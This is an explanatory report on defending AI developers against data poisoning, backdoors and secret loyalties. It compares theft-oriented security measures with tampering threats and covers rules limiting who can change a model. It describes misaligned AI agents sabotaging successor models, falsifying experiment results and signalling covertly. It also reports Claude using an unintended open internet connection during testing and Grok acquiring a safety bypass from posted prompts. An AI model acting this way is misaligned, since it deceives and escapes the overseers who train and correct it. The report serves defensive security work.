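# Security measures against data poisoning, secret loyalties and AI misbehaviour inside a developer's own systems

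## What tampering with an AI system means and who might do it

Tampering with an AI system means secretly changing the system, the data it learns from or the infrastructure that trains and runs it, so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, and a reviewer can compare two versions of a program line by line. A large AI model instead learns its behaviour from enormous amounts of data. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and nobody can yet read through them and see that a model has learned to favour one government or to write insecure code for one customer.

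AI companies and their advisers have worried more about theft than about tampering. A stolen copy of the weights gives the thief most of what the developer paid for, and the guidance from the research organisation RAND (2024), which later authors build on, deals only with theft. Work on tampering is newer. Much of its vocabulary dates from 2025 and 2026, and some of it is still unsettled.

### How a model is made, and where someone could change it

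A developer starts work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, by collecting data. It scrapes text and code from the public web, buys more from commercial aggregators, and runs filters to remove unwanted material. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get material into that collection. Someone inside the company may also be able to alter the stored data or the filters.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and each error leads to a small change in the weights. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and measures how well it predicts text held back from training. A person with the right access could alter the training code, the mix of data or a saved checkpoint. Crude edits to a checkpoint are a poor choice for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*,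 a report with recommendations for the US government, point out that adding random noise to the weights causes a jump in prediction error that stands out against earlier checkpoints. Banerjee adds in a separate essay on the same subject that developers in a hurry may not check for such a jump.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Staff fine-tune the model (train it further) on example conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also describe the conduct they want in a document, often called a constitution or model spec, and train the model to follow it. Changing the examples, the scores or the document can therefore change the model.

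To serve the model, the developer loads the weights onto servers and puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each user's message. Someone with access at this stage could rewrite the system prompt or swap the approved weights for a version trained elsewhere. Banerjee singles out the swap because clean training data does not protect against it.

The developer also uses its own models inside the company, often before or without public release, which is called internal deployment. These models write code and help with research, including research on the next model, so they work close to the data, code and checkpoints that a human attacker would want to reach. A compromised model would have much the same targets. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Joe Kwon, February 2026) lists what such a model would have to influence to pass its behaviour on to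 a successor: training data, design decisions, weights and checkpoints, or the prompts, constitutions and reinforcement learning that shape conduct.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security has three traditional aims, and Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI. Confidentiality means keeping weights, data and methods from people who have no permission to read or copy them. If an intruder copies the weights to a server abroad, confidentiality has failed, but the developer's own model works as before. Integrity means keeping weights, data, code and infrastructure free from secret or unauthorised changes. If an employee slips doctored conversations into a fine-tuning set, and the next release writes exploitable code for one customer, integrity has failed even though no information has leaked. Availability means keeping the service running. Banerjee and Aarne spend little time on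 it because outages cost companies revenue, so companies attend to them.

A change to a model breaches integrity if it is either secret or unauthorised. A chief executive may have full authority to order a change, but it still breaches integrity if the executive hides it from everyone else with a legitimate interest in how the model behaves.

### What a tampered model might do

The usual method is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne rank it above direct edits to the weights. Its effects can range from making a model slightly less capable to producing one that serves the interests of someone other than its developer.

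Model sabotage, as Banerjee and Aarne call it, is a mild form of tampering that makes a model less capable or causes it to waste computing power. States have sabotaged each other's technology in comparable ways. Stuxnet, the malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges by changing how they ran while operators saw normal readings. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to catch most sabotage of models. In a separate essay, Banerjee is a little less confident, because an attack might harm real work without lowering benchmark scores, and a lower score does not reveal its cause.

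Broad bias is a consistent slant, for instance towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, because the slant doesn't depend on a trigger. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Banerjee knows of no attack on pre-training data that produced a meaningful bias of this kind. The most cited case is the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles aimed at AI web crawlers, but he found no good evidence that these articles had changed how models behave.

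A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests when the testers do not happen to supply the trigger. Banerjee sees a trade-off for the attacker. A backdoor that activates in every American codebase would do great damage, but somebody would probably notice it before release. One that activates on a single obscure phrase is easier to hide but works only where that phrase appears.

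A secret loyalty is a trained tendency to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to developers, auditors or users. The literature calls this actor, which may be a state, a company or a person, the principal. Kwon distinguishes a secret loyalty from a backdoor by who chooses the behaviour. An attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response during training, whereas a model with a secret loyalty is given a goal and works out what would serve it. To do that, the model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge the risk of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne instead base the distinction on how capable the model is. On their account, the same poisoning technique might give a weak model a simple bias and a strong one a loyalty it can scheme to serve. They judged in 2026 that models did not yet have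 the awareness and agency for this, but expected that to change in the near future.

Loyalties also differ among themselves. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe the threat in a conference paper, and in their summary of it, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (May 2026), they set out two scales:

- **Activation breadth** is the range of circumstances that set the loyalty off. At the narrow end a password does it. At the wide end the model weighs every interaction for a chance to help its principal.
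- **Action breadth** is how much the model decides for itself. At the narrow end it takes one step fixed in advance, such as inserting a specific flaw into code. At the wide end it picks whatever would help the principal most.

A tampered model can be narrow in when it misbehaves but wide in what it does, or the reverse. A password might switch on a model that then uses its own judgement, or a model might look for an opportunity in every coding job but only ever insert the same flaw. The classic backdoor is narrow in both respects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built slightly wider models to test whether auditors could detect the tampering. These models encouraged users towards violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help one chosen politician. Otherwise, they behaved like standard assistants.

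### Where authors disagree about secret loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar already used the term in April 2025, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Several definitions followed in 2026, and they cover different sets of models.

Definitions of a secret loyalty differ on whether it must be intentional. In the May 2026 summary, Kwon and colleagues require that someone "intentionally caused" the model to serve the principal. The abstract of their conference paper omits this condition and defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. In July 2025, observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended behaviour that came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI is right, Grok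 4 does not meet the first definition but arguably meets the second. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes deliberate loyalties from hidden goals that arise by accident in training. This distinction matters in practice because investigators can trace and lock out the person behind a deliberate loyalty, while an accidental one may come back in the next training run.

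Authors also differ on whether a secret loyalty needs a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe "sophisticated secret loyalties" as needing no specific trigger, while Kwon counts loyalties that a password switches on. Lamerton and Roger, who define only the narrow variety, require a private activation condition. They also require that someone install the loyalty before deployment, that the baseline model lack it, that the model not reveal it, and that it do harm when active. Their test models therefore meet their own definition but would not qualify as the sophisticated kind that Banerjee and Aarne fear most, so evidence about one kind is weak evidence about the other.

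Definitions of a secret loyalty also differ on who it must be hidden from. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) requires concealment from "other legitimate actors, including the AI developer". On a strict reading, that excludes a loyalty that a whole company knows about and hides from its customers. The summary by Kwon and colleagues would include it, because its wording covers concealment from operators, auditors, users and other affected parties.

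### Who might do it, and what access they need

Banerjee and Aarne think states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations are the most likely to tamper with AI systems. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including executives and, increasingly, AI agents. A misaligned agent has developed goals its developer did not intend, and it might tamper with its successor's training to preserve those goals.

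| Culprit | Access needed | What they could reach | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | None for public data; otherwise a network intrusion, a recruited employee or a compromised supplier | Potentially every stage | Diplomatic cost and retaliation if discovered |
| Employees | The access their job already gives them | Post-training data, filters, training code or checkpoints, depending on the job | Their own permissions; prosecution |
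| Executives | Legitimate access, plus authority to override controls or direct staff | Potentially every stage | Weak internal checks on senior people |
| Misaligned AI agents | The tools and permissions the developer grants for internal work | Data and code for successor models | Their ability and the environment they run in |
| Poorly resourced groups | The ability to publish online | Public pre-training data | Little money or skill; crude poison is easier to catch |

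The main distinction is between tampering with pre-training and tampering with post-training. An outsider can poison public pre-training data without breaking into anything, but has little control over what happens next. Filters may remove the material, the developer may not select it, and later training may undo its effect. Such poisoning does sometimes work. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025, which created a way around the safety restrictions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Banerjee describes Grok 4 acquiring a similar weakness from prompts that Pliny had posted on X, apparently without intending to poison anything. Both cases involve simple backdoors, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether anyone could instil a sophisticated loyalty this indirectly.

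Most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's account. User feedback is an exception, since some developers train on the ratings the public gives to answers. An insider can study the filters before writing the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly because they think of poisoning as coming from the internet.

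Views on who is most likely to tamper with an AI system depend on the kind of tampering. For attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne rank states first and call insiders moderately likely. They rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and leave criminals out of the top group because ransomware and theft pay better. For secret loyalties, Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk. Banerjee's 2026 essay on loyalties names both company leadership and state actors. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring, and he expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over. These are judgements about motive and opportunity, and none of these authors cites a confirmed case of an executive or a state installing a loyalty in a released model.

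### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave the field a common scale of security levels, ranked by how strong an attacker a system can withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at model weights. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one and used those estimates to assign defences to each level. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below it.

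| Level | Whom the system should stop | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights kept on servers and off staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that protects weights during use; hardware limits on output |
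| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

Multi-party authorisation is a rule, enforced by the system, that no one person can make a given change alone. It enters at SL3 because SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL5, the top level, is defined more cautiously than the levels below it, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop its attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes those attackers as having the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its experts disagreed sharply about what SL4 and SL5 would take. Some thought the SL3 measures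 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

RAND acknowledged that integrity matters but put tampering outside its report's scope, and it excluded data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning seldom helps a thief take weights. It focused on weights partly because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and whoever holds them needs little more than hardware to run it. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand word fragments with the finished model. Weights also seemed feasible to protect because they run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot, and most people who use them never need to read out the whole file.

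Neither argument carries over well to tampering. A poisoner doesn't need to move terabytes; in one experiment, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. RAND also judged training data harder to secure than weights because so much of it comes from sources outside the company's control, and a poisoner can exploit that lack of control.

Later work has widened the aim unevenly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposed a national programme to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to research know-how, again to prevent disclosure. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers integrity most fully. It lists integrity as an objective alongside confidentiality and availability, requires companies to isolate and screen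 outside data before use, and classes misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat. For those models, it relies on defences against states that also apply to them, and leaves more specific measures for a later version.

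## Work out which defences against weight theft also stop tampering

A company can protect its weights well against theft and still be vulnerable to tampering. The risk depends on which of its defences against theft also stop tampering.

It helps to check each defence against three culprits: an outsider who publishes poisoned material, an insider (or an intruder using an insider's account), and a misbehaving AI agent inside the company.

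The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes the usual defences against theft in close to their strongest form. It centres on the SL5 Network, a closed network with no outside connections. Smaller networks inside it, called Weight Enclaves, hold the most sensitive models and every machine that works directly on their weights. The standard describes the enclaves as air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from other networks, though code can still enter and model outputs leave through controlled gateways.

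### Terabytes out, megabytes in

Egress control limits what can leave a network, and to where. In the SL5 draft, hardware caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. A company sets the cap low enough that copying the weights would take too long to be practical, so the cap works even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues state that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave.

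That assumption is sound for theft but doesn't help against poisoning, as a worked example shows. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the weights take up 10 terabytes. If the company sets its cap so that copying them out would take a year, the cap is about 317 kilobytes a second.

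Banerjee and Aarne's example of poison is the experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor. The documents average 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, or 287,500 in total. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so the whole set is about 1.2 megabytes.

| What moves | Direction | Size | Time at 317 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 5-trillion-parameter model | Out | 10 terabytes | 1 year |
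| Poison set | In | 1.2 megabytes | Under 4 seconds |
| Full training set | In | 400 terabytes | 40 years |

An outbound cap doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in, and adding an inbound cap wouldn't either. Banerjee and Aarne assume 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a training set of 100 trillion tokens, or about 400 terabytes. Any inbound cap high enough to admit the training set would also easily admit the poison, which makes up about one token in 350 million.

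The experiment covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, so applying its result to one of 5 trillion is an extrapolation. This matters little, because even if the larger model needed a thousand times as much poisoned data, the set would still pass in about an hour.

The cap doesn't stop insiders either, since an employee can edit a fine-tuning file without sending anything out. It does more against an AI agent, because it stops the agent copying its own weights to an outside server. But an agent that wants to sabotage its successor can do so from inside the developer's systems. The example cap would also let through about 27 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for messages or code. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a strong model in the enclave could send out only high-level experiment plans for weaker models outside to carry out, but a plan of a few kilobytes is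 enough to ruin an experiment.

### Network isolation

Cutting a network off from the internet helps prevent weight theft, and it also makes tampering much harder for remote attackers. A foreign intelligence service that could otherwise log in from abroad and alter a checkpoint would need a person or a device on site.

Keeping intruders out doesn't stop poisoned web pages, because the developer brings them in itself. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require all outside data to wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated screening either clears the data or quarantines it, and people review at least a sample of what is quarantined. The rule covers anything a model might take as input, including prompts, code, configuration files and images. The developer also records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when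 detectors improve.

All this gives the company a single entry point to watch, but the protection depends on how well the company screens incoming data. Without screening, an air gap does nothing to stop poisoning from outside. According to the paper, reliable detection of poisoned content "remains an open research problem", and the best available methods will not hold against sophisticated attackers.

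Employees are already inside the security perimeter, so the SL5 design restrains them with rules about what they can do there. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in a Weight Enclave. The design also bans interactive coding there, so an engineer can't open a session on the machine that holds a checkpoint and start changing it.

Isolation stops AI agents from attacking outside systems or contacting outside accomplices, provided the isolation is real. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a third-party environment used in Anthropic's cybersecurity testing was not supposed to have unrestricted internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found and used it. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the environment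 as its only layer of containment, and has since added others, including technical checks that test environments are isolated.

Isolation also leaves an agent able to sabotage the work inside its own environment. Thiergart and colleagues allow models to write and run research experiments on the wider SL5 Network without full human review of the code. These experiments run in confined environments with few privileges, well away from the weights. This avoids delaying research and protects the enclaves, but an agent could still falsify a result without leaving its environment.

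### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, so someone who steals a drive or taps a cable cannot read the encrypted weights. It also gives some protection against tampering, since a person without the key cannot write a meaningful alteration into an encrypted file. Many systems add a check that detects any change made in transit. Thiergart and colleagues call for both secrecy and this detection of changes for traffic between the chips in an enclave.

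However, a poisoner often has permission to write to the training data. Suppose an employee whose job is to add example conversations to a fine-tuning set adds 250 doctored ones. The storage system encrypts them with the company's key, as it does every other file. The training program has the key, so it decrypts the conversations and trains on them. Nobody has read anything they shouldn't have, and no check has failed. A digital signature would not help either if the employee, or a colleague who missed the problem, signed the file after the poison was added, because the signature proves only who approved the file and that it has not changed since.

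RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* separates protection against theft from protection against tampering in its table of controls. One family of controls covers confidentiality and secure storage, and another covers the integrity of models and related files. Both apply from design through to operation.

Ordinary encryption has another gap, which is that a chip has to decrypt the weights in order to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to close it. The chip keeps data in a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker has full control of the operating system. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, it works like this:

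1. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in software) signed by the manufacturer, and it records what it has loaded.
2. It signs that record with a key built into the chip. Anyone about to send it data can check the signature first. This is attestation.
3. Encrypted data arrives. The accelerator shuts the host computer out of the relevant memory and only then decrypts the data.
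4. It runs code that carries a valid signature, encrypts the results, and only then lets the host back in.

This helps protect integrity as well as secrecy. An administrator who controls the host, or an AI agent that has gained control of it, can't overwrite weights in the protected memory or slip in an unsigned version of the training code. Attestation can also support inference verification, which checks that outputs came from the approved weights.

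It doesn't protect against bad data, though. If the approved training program runs on a poisoned data set, it produces a poisoned model with a valid attestation. And if an insider or agent gets harmful code through review and signing, that code is treated like any other approved code.

The technology is also unfinished for this purpose. Nvidia described confidential computing on its H100 chips in 2023, but Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of accelerators that meet all their requirements as an open question. They also worry that an attacker could leak data through a sequence of individually harmless operations. One possible remedy they give is for the firmware to enforce an approved order of operations, but they do not yet know whether this is feasible for training or fine-tuning.

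### Hardware, buildings and staff

All the defences in the previous section depend on a trustworthy chip, but the manufacturer or someone in its factory could build in a hardware backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a backdoor would bypass every other mechanism. They want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, for example by confirming that the chips reject unsigned firmware. For encrypted traffic between sites, they require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one flawed product does not expose the link.

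These checks protect integrity against rigged equipment, but they don't cover data the developer scrapes from the web. They could cover data the developer buys, but only if it treats data vendors as suppliers, like chipmakers. RAND does this, listing datasets under supply chain security alongside tools and software dependencies.

Physical security in the SL5 draft follows American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Any machine with network access to protected information must be kept in a "Red Zone", a normally windowless enclosure with interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules make it hard to swap a drive or plant a device. They also force a malicious employee to work on site, but a colleague across the room is unlikely to notice a few altered lines in a data file.

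The shielding is also a precaution against AI agents. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a well-equipped spy can read, and Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model could learn to vary those signals to communicate covertly. They therefore require shielded racks for enclave systems that process protected models. This channel is speculative, and the shielding does not restrict the agent's ordinary network access.

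Reducing the number of people with access affects insiders most directly. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, with the custodians of the weights at the top. Under their scheme, everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and the company repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, with the shortest interval for the top level. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help.

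Two problems arise when a company uses this measure against tampering. First, the levels depend on access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. A company that interprets this narrowly could give a low level to a contractor who writes fine-tuning data, although that person can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Second, the measure leaves power with the people who keep their access. Banerjee and Aarne raise this problem about splitting up knowledge of the data filters, which leaves only a few researchers who understand the whole system. A small circle of trusted people helps an executive who wants to install a secret loyalty, which is one reason the SL5 draft also asks for multi-party authorisation of sensitive operations.

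### The measures compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each measure works, not on trials. "Helps" means the measure removes a good part of the risk by itself.

| Measure | Outside poisoning | Insider tampering | Misbehaving AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | **Helps partly.** Sends outside data through one gate, but screening there is weak | **Helps partly.** Keeps out remote intruders; staff inside keep their access | **Helps partly.** Cuts off outside systems; internal data and code stay within reach |
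| Egress limits | **Does nothing.** The poison is coming in | **Does nothing.** The change never has to leave | **Helps partly.** Stops the agent copying weights out, but not sabotage |
| Encryption | **Does nothing.** The developer encrypts the poison with the rest | **Helps partly.** Stops people without keys or write permission | **Helps partly.** Stops an agent without keys or write permission |
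| Confidential computing | **Does nothing.** Approved code will train on poisoned data | **Helps partly.** Protects weights and code in use from whoever runs the host | **Helps partly.** Same protection; harmful code that passes review still runs |
| Hardened hardware and vetted suppliers | **Does nothing** about web data; could help with bought data | **Helps partly.** Blocks altered chips and firmware | **Helps partly.** Stops the agent rewriting the firmware that restricts it |
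| Physical security | **Does nothing.** The poisoner never visits | **Helps partly.** Prevents swapped drives and planted devices | **Helps partly.** Blocks covert signals, but not sabotage over the network |
| Fewer people with access | **Does nothing.** Publishing needs no access | **Helps,** if it covers data and code; those who remain hold more power | **Does nothing,** unless the same limits apply to agents |

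The measures are weakest in the first column, because a company could put all of them in place and still train on a poisoned web page that its screening missed. The other two columns look better mainly because insiders and agents sometimes need the same access as a thief. The measures mostly don't help when insiders or agents can do damage through the work the company has assigned to them.

### What the SL5 draft leaves for later

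Thiergart and colleagues are aware of much of this. Besides discussing the staging area, they class poisoned training data as a form of malicious code, so a company's normal routines for alerts and updates cover it. They ask companies to keep and study samples of the poisoned data they detect. They also foresee attackers planting text to mislead the AI systems that review code.

The draft is nonetheless a first revision and far from a complete standard. It is an overlay, or set of additions, to the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and it covers only part of that catalogue. Its requirements were chosen because they take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering chips with particular features, so that SL5 remains achievable by 2028 or 2029. The full version is meant to build on existing US government standards for sensitive systems.

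Under this way of choosing, many integrity controls, such as a rule about who reviews a data set, had less claim to a place in the first revision because they take only months to introduce. Walls, shielding and bandwidth caps are prominent because they take longer to build, so their prominence is little guide to which measures would do most against a poisoner.

The omission matters most for AI models, because the draft's only defences against a misaligned model are those meant for states. Some of these transfer well, such as memory that the host can't access. Others transfer badly because an intelligence service has to get into the company, whereas the company gives an AI agent access and asks it to work on the next model.

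The draft does not yet specify bandwidth limits or how to certify that a poison detector withstands deliberate evasion. It is also unclear whether a company certifying its own secure rooms provides much assurance. Training across several sites is a particular problem because the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves in different buildings, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

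The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says it aims to make SL5 an option that American AI companies could activate within three to six months of deciding to. It also thinks that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems can automate AI research. If that is right, companies will be giving agents a large share of their research before the strongest protections are in place.

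### Anthropic's isolated environments

Anthropic's recent experience gives some idea of how far a company can get. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that the company updates over time, included two experimental security projects, one on a mock research environment under extreme security and one on inference verification.

In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the mock environment from 15 May to 30 September so that it could put people on more ordinary security improvements. It added that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

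By 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the project's substantive goals. It had built prototypes of its main workflows and infrastructure as they would look under extreme security, and had examined the systems that would take longest to convert to air-gapped operation. It spent most of its effort running workloads in these environments to see how much they would reduce productivity, and gave less attention to physical security. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

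This is real progress, although Anthropic is reporting on itself and a prototype is weaker evidence than a working system. It also doesn't fully answer the doubts from May. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, is probably the easiest part of the business to isolate, because requests go in and answers come out through a narrow channel. Research is harder to isolate, since people and agents constantly bring in new code and data. Isolating inference also mainly protects finished weights against theft or substitution, so if somebody has poisoned the training data, the isolated servers will run the poisoned model.

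Press reports suggest that the work then grew. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution, said no incident had prompted it, and did not rule out a further delay. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) adds that Anthropic was introducing isolated clusters, had moved more than 100 specialists to security and had fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities.

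### What the protection costs

None of these sources quantifies how much isolation reduces productivity, and Anthropic has published no figure from its trials. Its delay of at least six weeks is the closest thing to an estimate, but a poor one, because the company was also using the time to raise its standards for how its models behave.

The sources do agree that the drawback is slower research. Researchers work by trying things quickly, and an enclave that admits only tested and signed code slows each attempt. Thiergart and colleagues accept looser rules outside the enclaves for this reason. Banerjee and Aarne say that many integrity measures also carry "significant productivity taxes", and that this friction keeps companies from adopting them.

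Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and weight theft that it activated in May 2025, proved feasible. But the standard aimed to withstand most attackers, which is much less demanding than stopping the most capable states.

Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that don't. Companies also have less commercial reason to prevent tampering than theft. A stolen model may turn up in a competitor's product, but Nevo points out that a backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in a war doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

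A company can tolerate only so much friction from security measures, so one that cares about both threats should choose them carefully. Shielded racks and caps on outbound data may be worth having against a state that wants the weights, but they add little protection against tampering. Signed code, tight limits on who can write to training data, and proper screening of incoming data address tampering more directly, and a company can adopt them without waiting for a new building or a new generation of chips.

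## Limit who can change a model, including those in charge

A company needs to know every way to change a model before it can limit who does so. Weights and training data are the obvious places to guard, but one person can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by editing a paragraph of instructions or a server setting.

### Every route to a model's behaviour

The routes in this table follow the stages of building and serving a model. Reward models and graders here are the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

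| Route | What a change there can do | Why a company might overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach new behaviour, including backdoors | A few hundred altered examples look like ordinary work |
| Training code | Change which data the model learns from, and how strongly | Engineers edit this code every day |
| Reward models and graders | Give high scores to answers that favour someone, so that training makes them more common | The example conversations stay clean |
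| Written specification of behaviour | Change the conduct that staff and graders train the model towards | It looks like a policy document |
| Weights | Replace the approved model with one trained elsewhere | The records of the approved model's training are still accurate |
| System prompt | Change conduct at once, for every user | It is a short text that product staff update often |
| Deployment settings | Send some users to a different model, or switch off a monitor | Operations staff control them, not researchers |

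For each route to changing a model, the company needs a list of the people and software accounts that can make changes, and of the people who can grant that permission. Companies easily forget the people who grant it, but an administrator who can add names to an access list can add their own, and so in practice holds every permission the list grants.

An incident at xAI in 2025 showed how easily someone can change a system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X, xAI's social network. Grok then commented on claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on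 a political topic, in breach of internal policy. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes, but said it "was circumvented".

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems miss.

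xAI did not explain who made the change or how they got round the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders can't tell, then, whether a junior engineer evaded the rule or a senior person set it aside. But xAI's promise that employees would no longer be able to skip review implies that at least one previously could. Engadget also describes an earlier unapproved prompt change, in February, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee.

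Users noticed the May change within a day because it was so clumsy. A prompt that slightly tilted answers on one subject might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so publishing prompts is useful. But xAI's promise to publish its prompts proved inadequate in July 2025, when Grok gave answers containing Nazi references. xAI traced the problem to an update to an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about such disclosures, found that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically on deployment.

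xAI was still more open than most of its rivals. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems. Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights but not the prompts of their own hosted services.

### Dividing up the power to make changes

Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their current job needs, and removing those permissions when the job changes. A researcher who studies the training data needs to read it but rarely needs to edit it. A contractor who writes example conversations can submit them to a queue without being able to alter the approved set. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with a model and the number of accounts worth stealing. It does not stop someone from making a harmful change that their job gives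 them permission to make.

Separation of duties splits the work of changing a model so that no one person controls all of it. The engineer who writes a change does not approve it, and the person who approves it does not deploy it. Forethought recommends dividing model development among different teams and having several people review all the code.

With multi-party authorisation, software rejects a change until enough people have approved it with their own credentials. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for edits to datasets, updates to the filters that screen data, and releases of new models.

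The security of an approval rule depends on who the approvers are as well as how many there are. If any two of 40 engineers can approve a change, 780 pairs could collude, and a dishonest engineer needs to persuade only one of 39 colleagues. If the change instead needs one approval from a five-person data team and one from a five-person evaluation team, there are only 25 possible pairs, and a dishonest member of either team has just five people to approach, all in another department. The drawback is that ten people now hold a power that 40 used to share, which makes abuse easier for anyone who can appoint or pressure those ten.

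Strict approval rules can delay the response if a model starts giving dangerous answers at night and the second approver is asleep. Companies therefore need emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, so that one person can act at once. Because it is also a convenient excuse for skipping review, it should allow very little. The person on call needs to be able to shut the model down or restore the last approved version, but rarely needs to install a new one. The access should expire within hours, and using it should immediately alert people outside that person's chain of command. Someone who wasn't involved should then review what happened. Restoring an old version may bring back a weakness that staff had fixed, but it gives a saboteur far less freedom than writing a new prompt.

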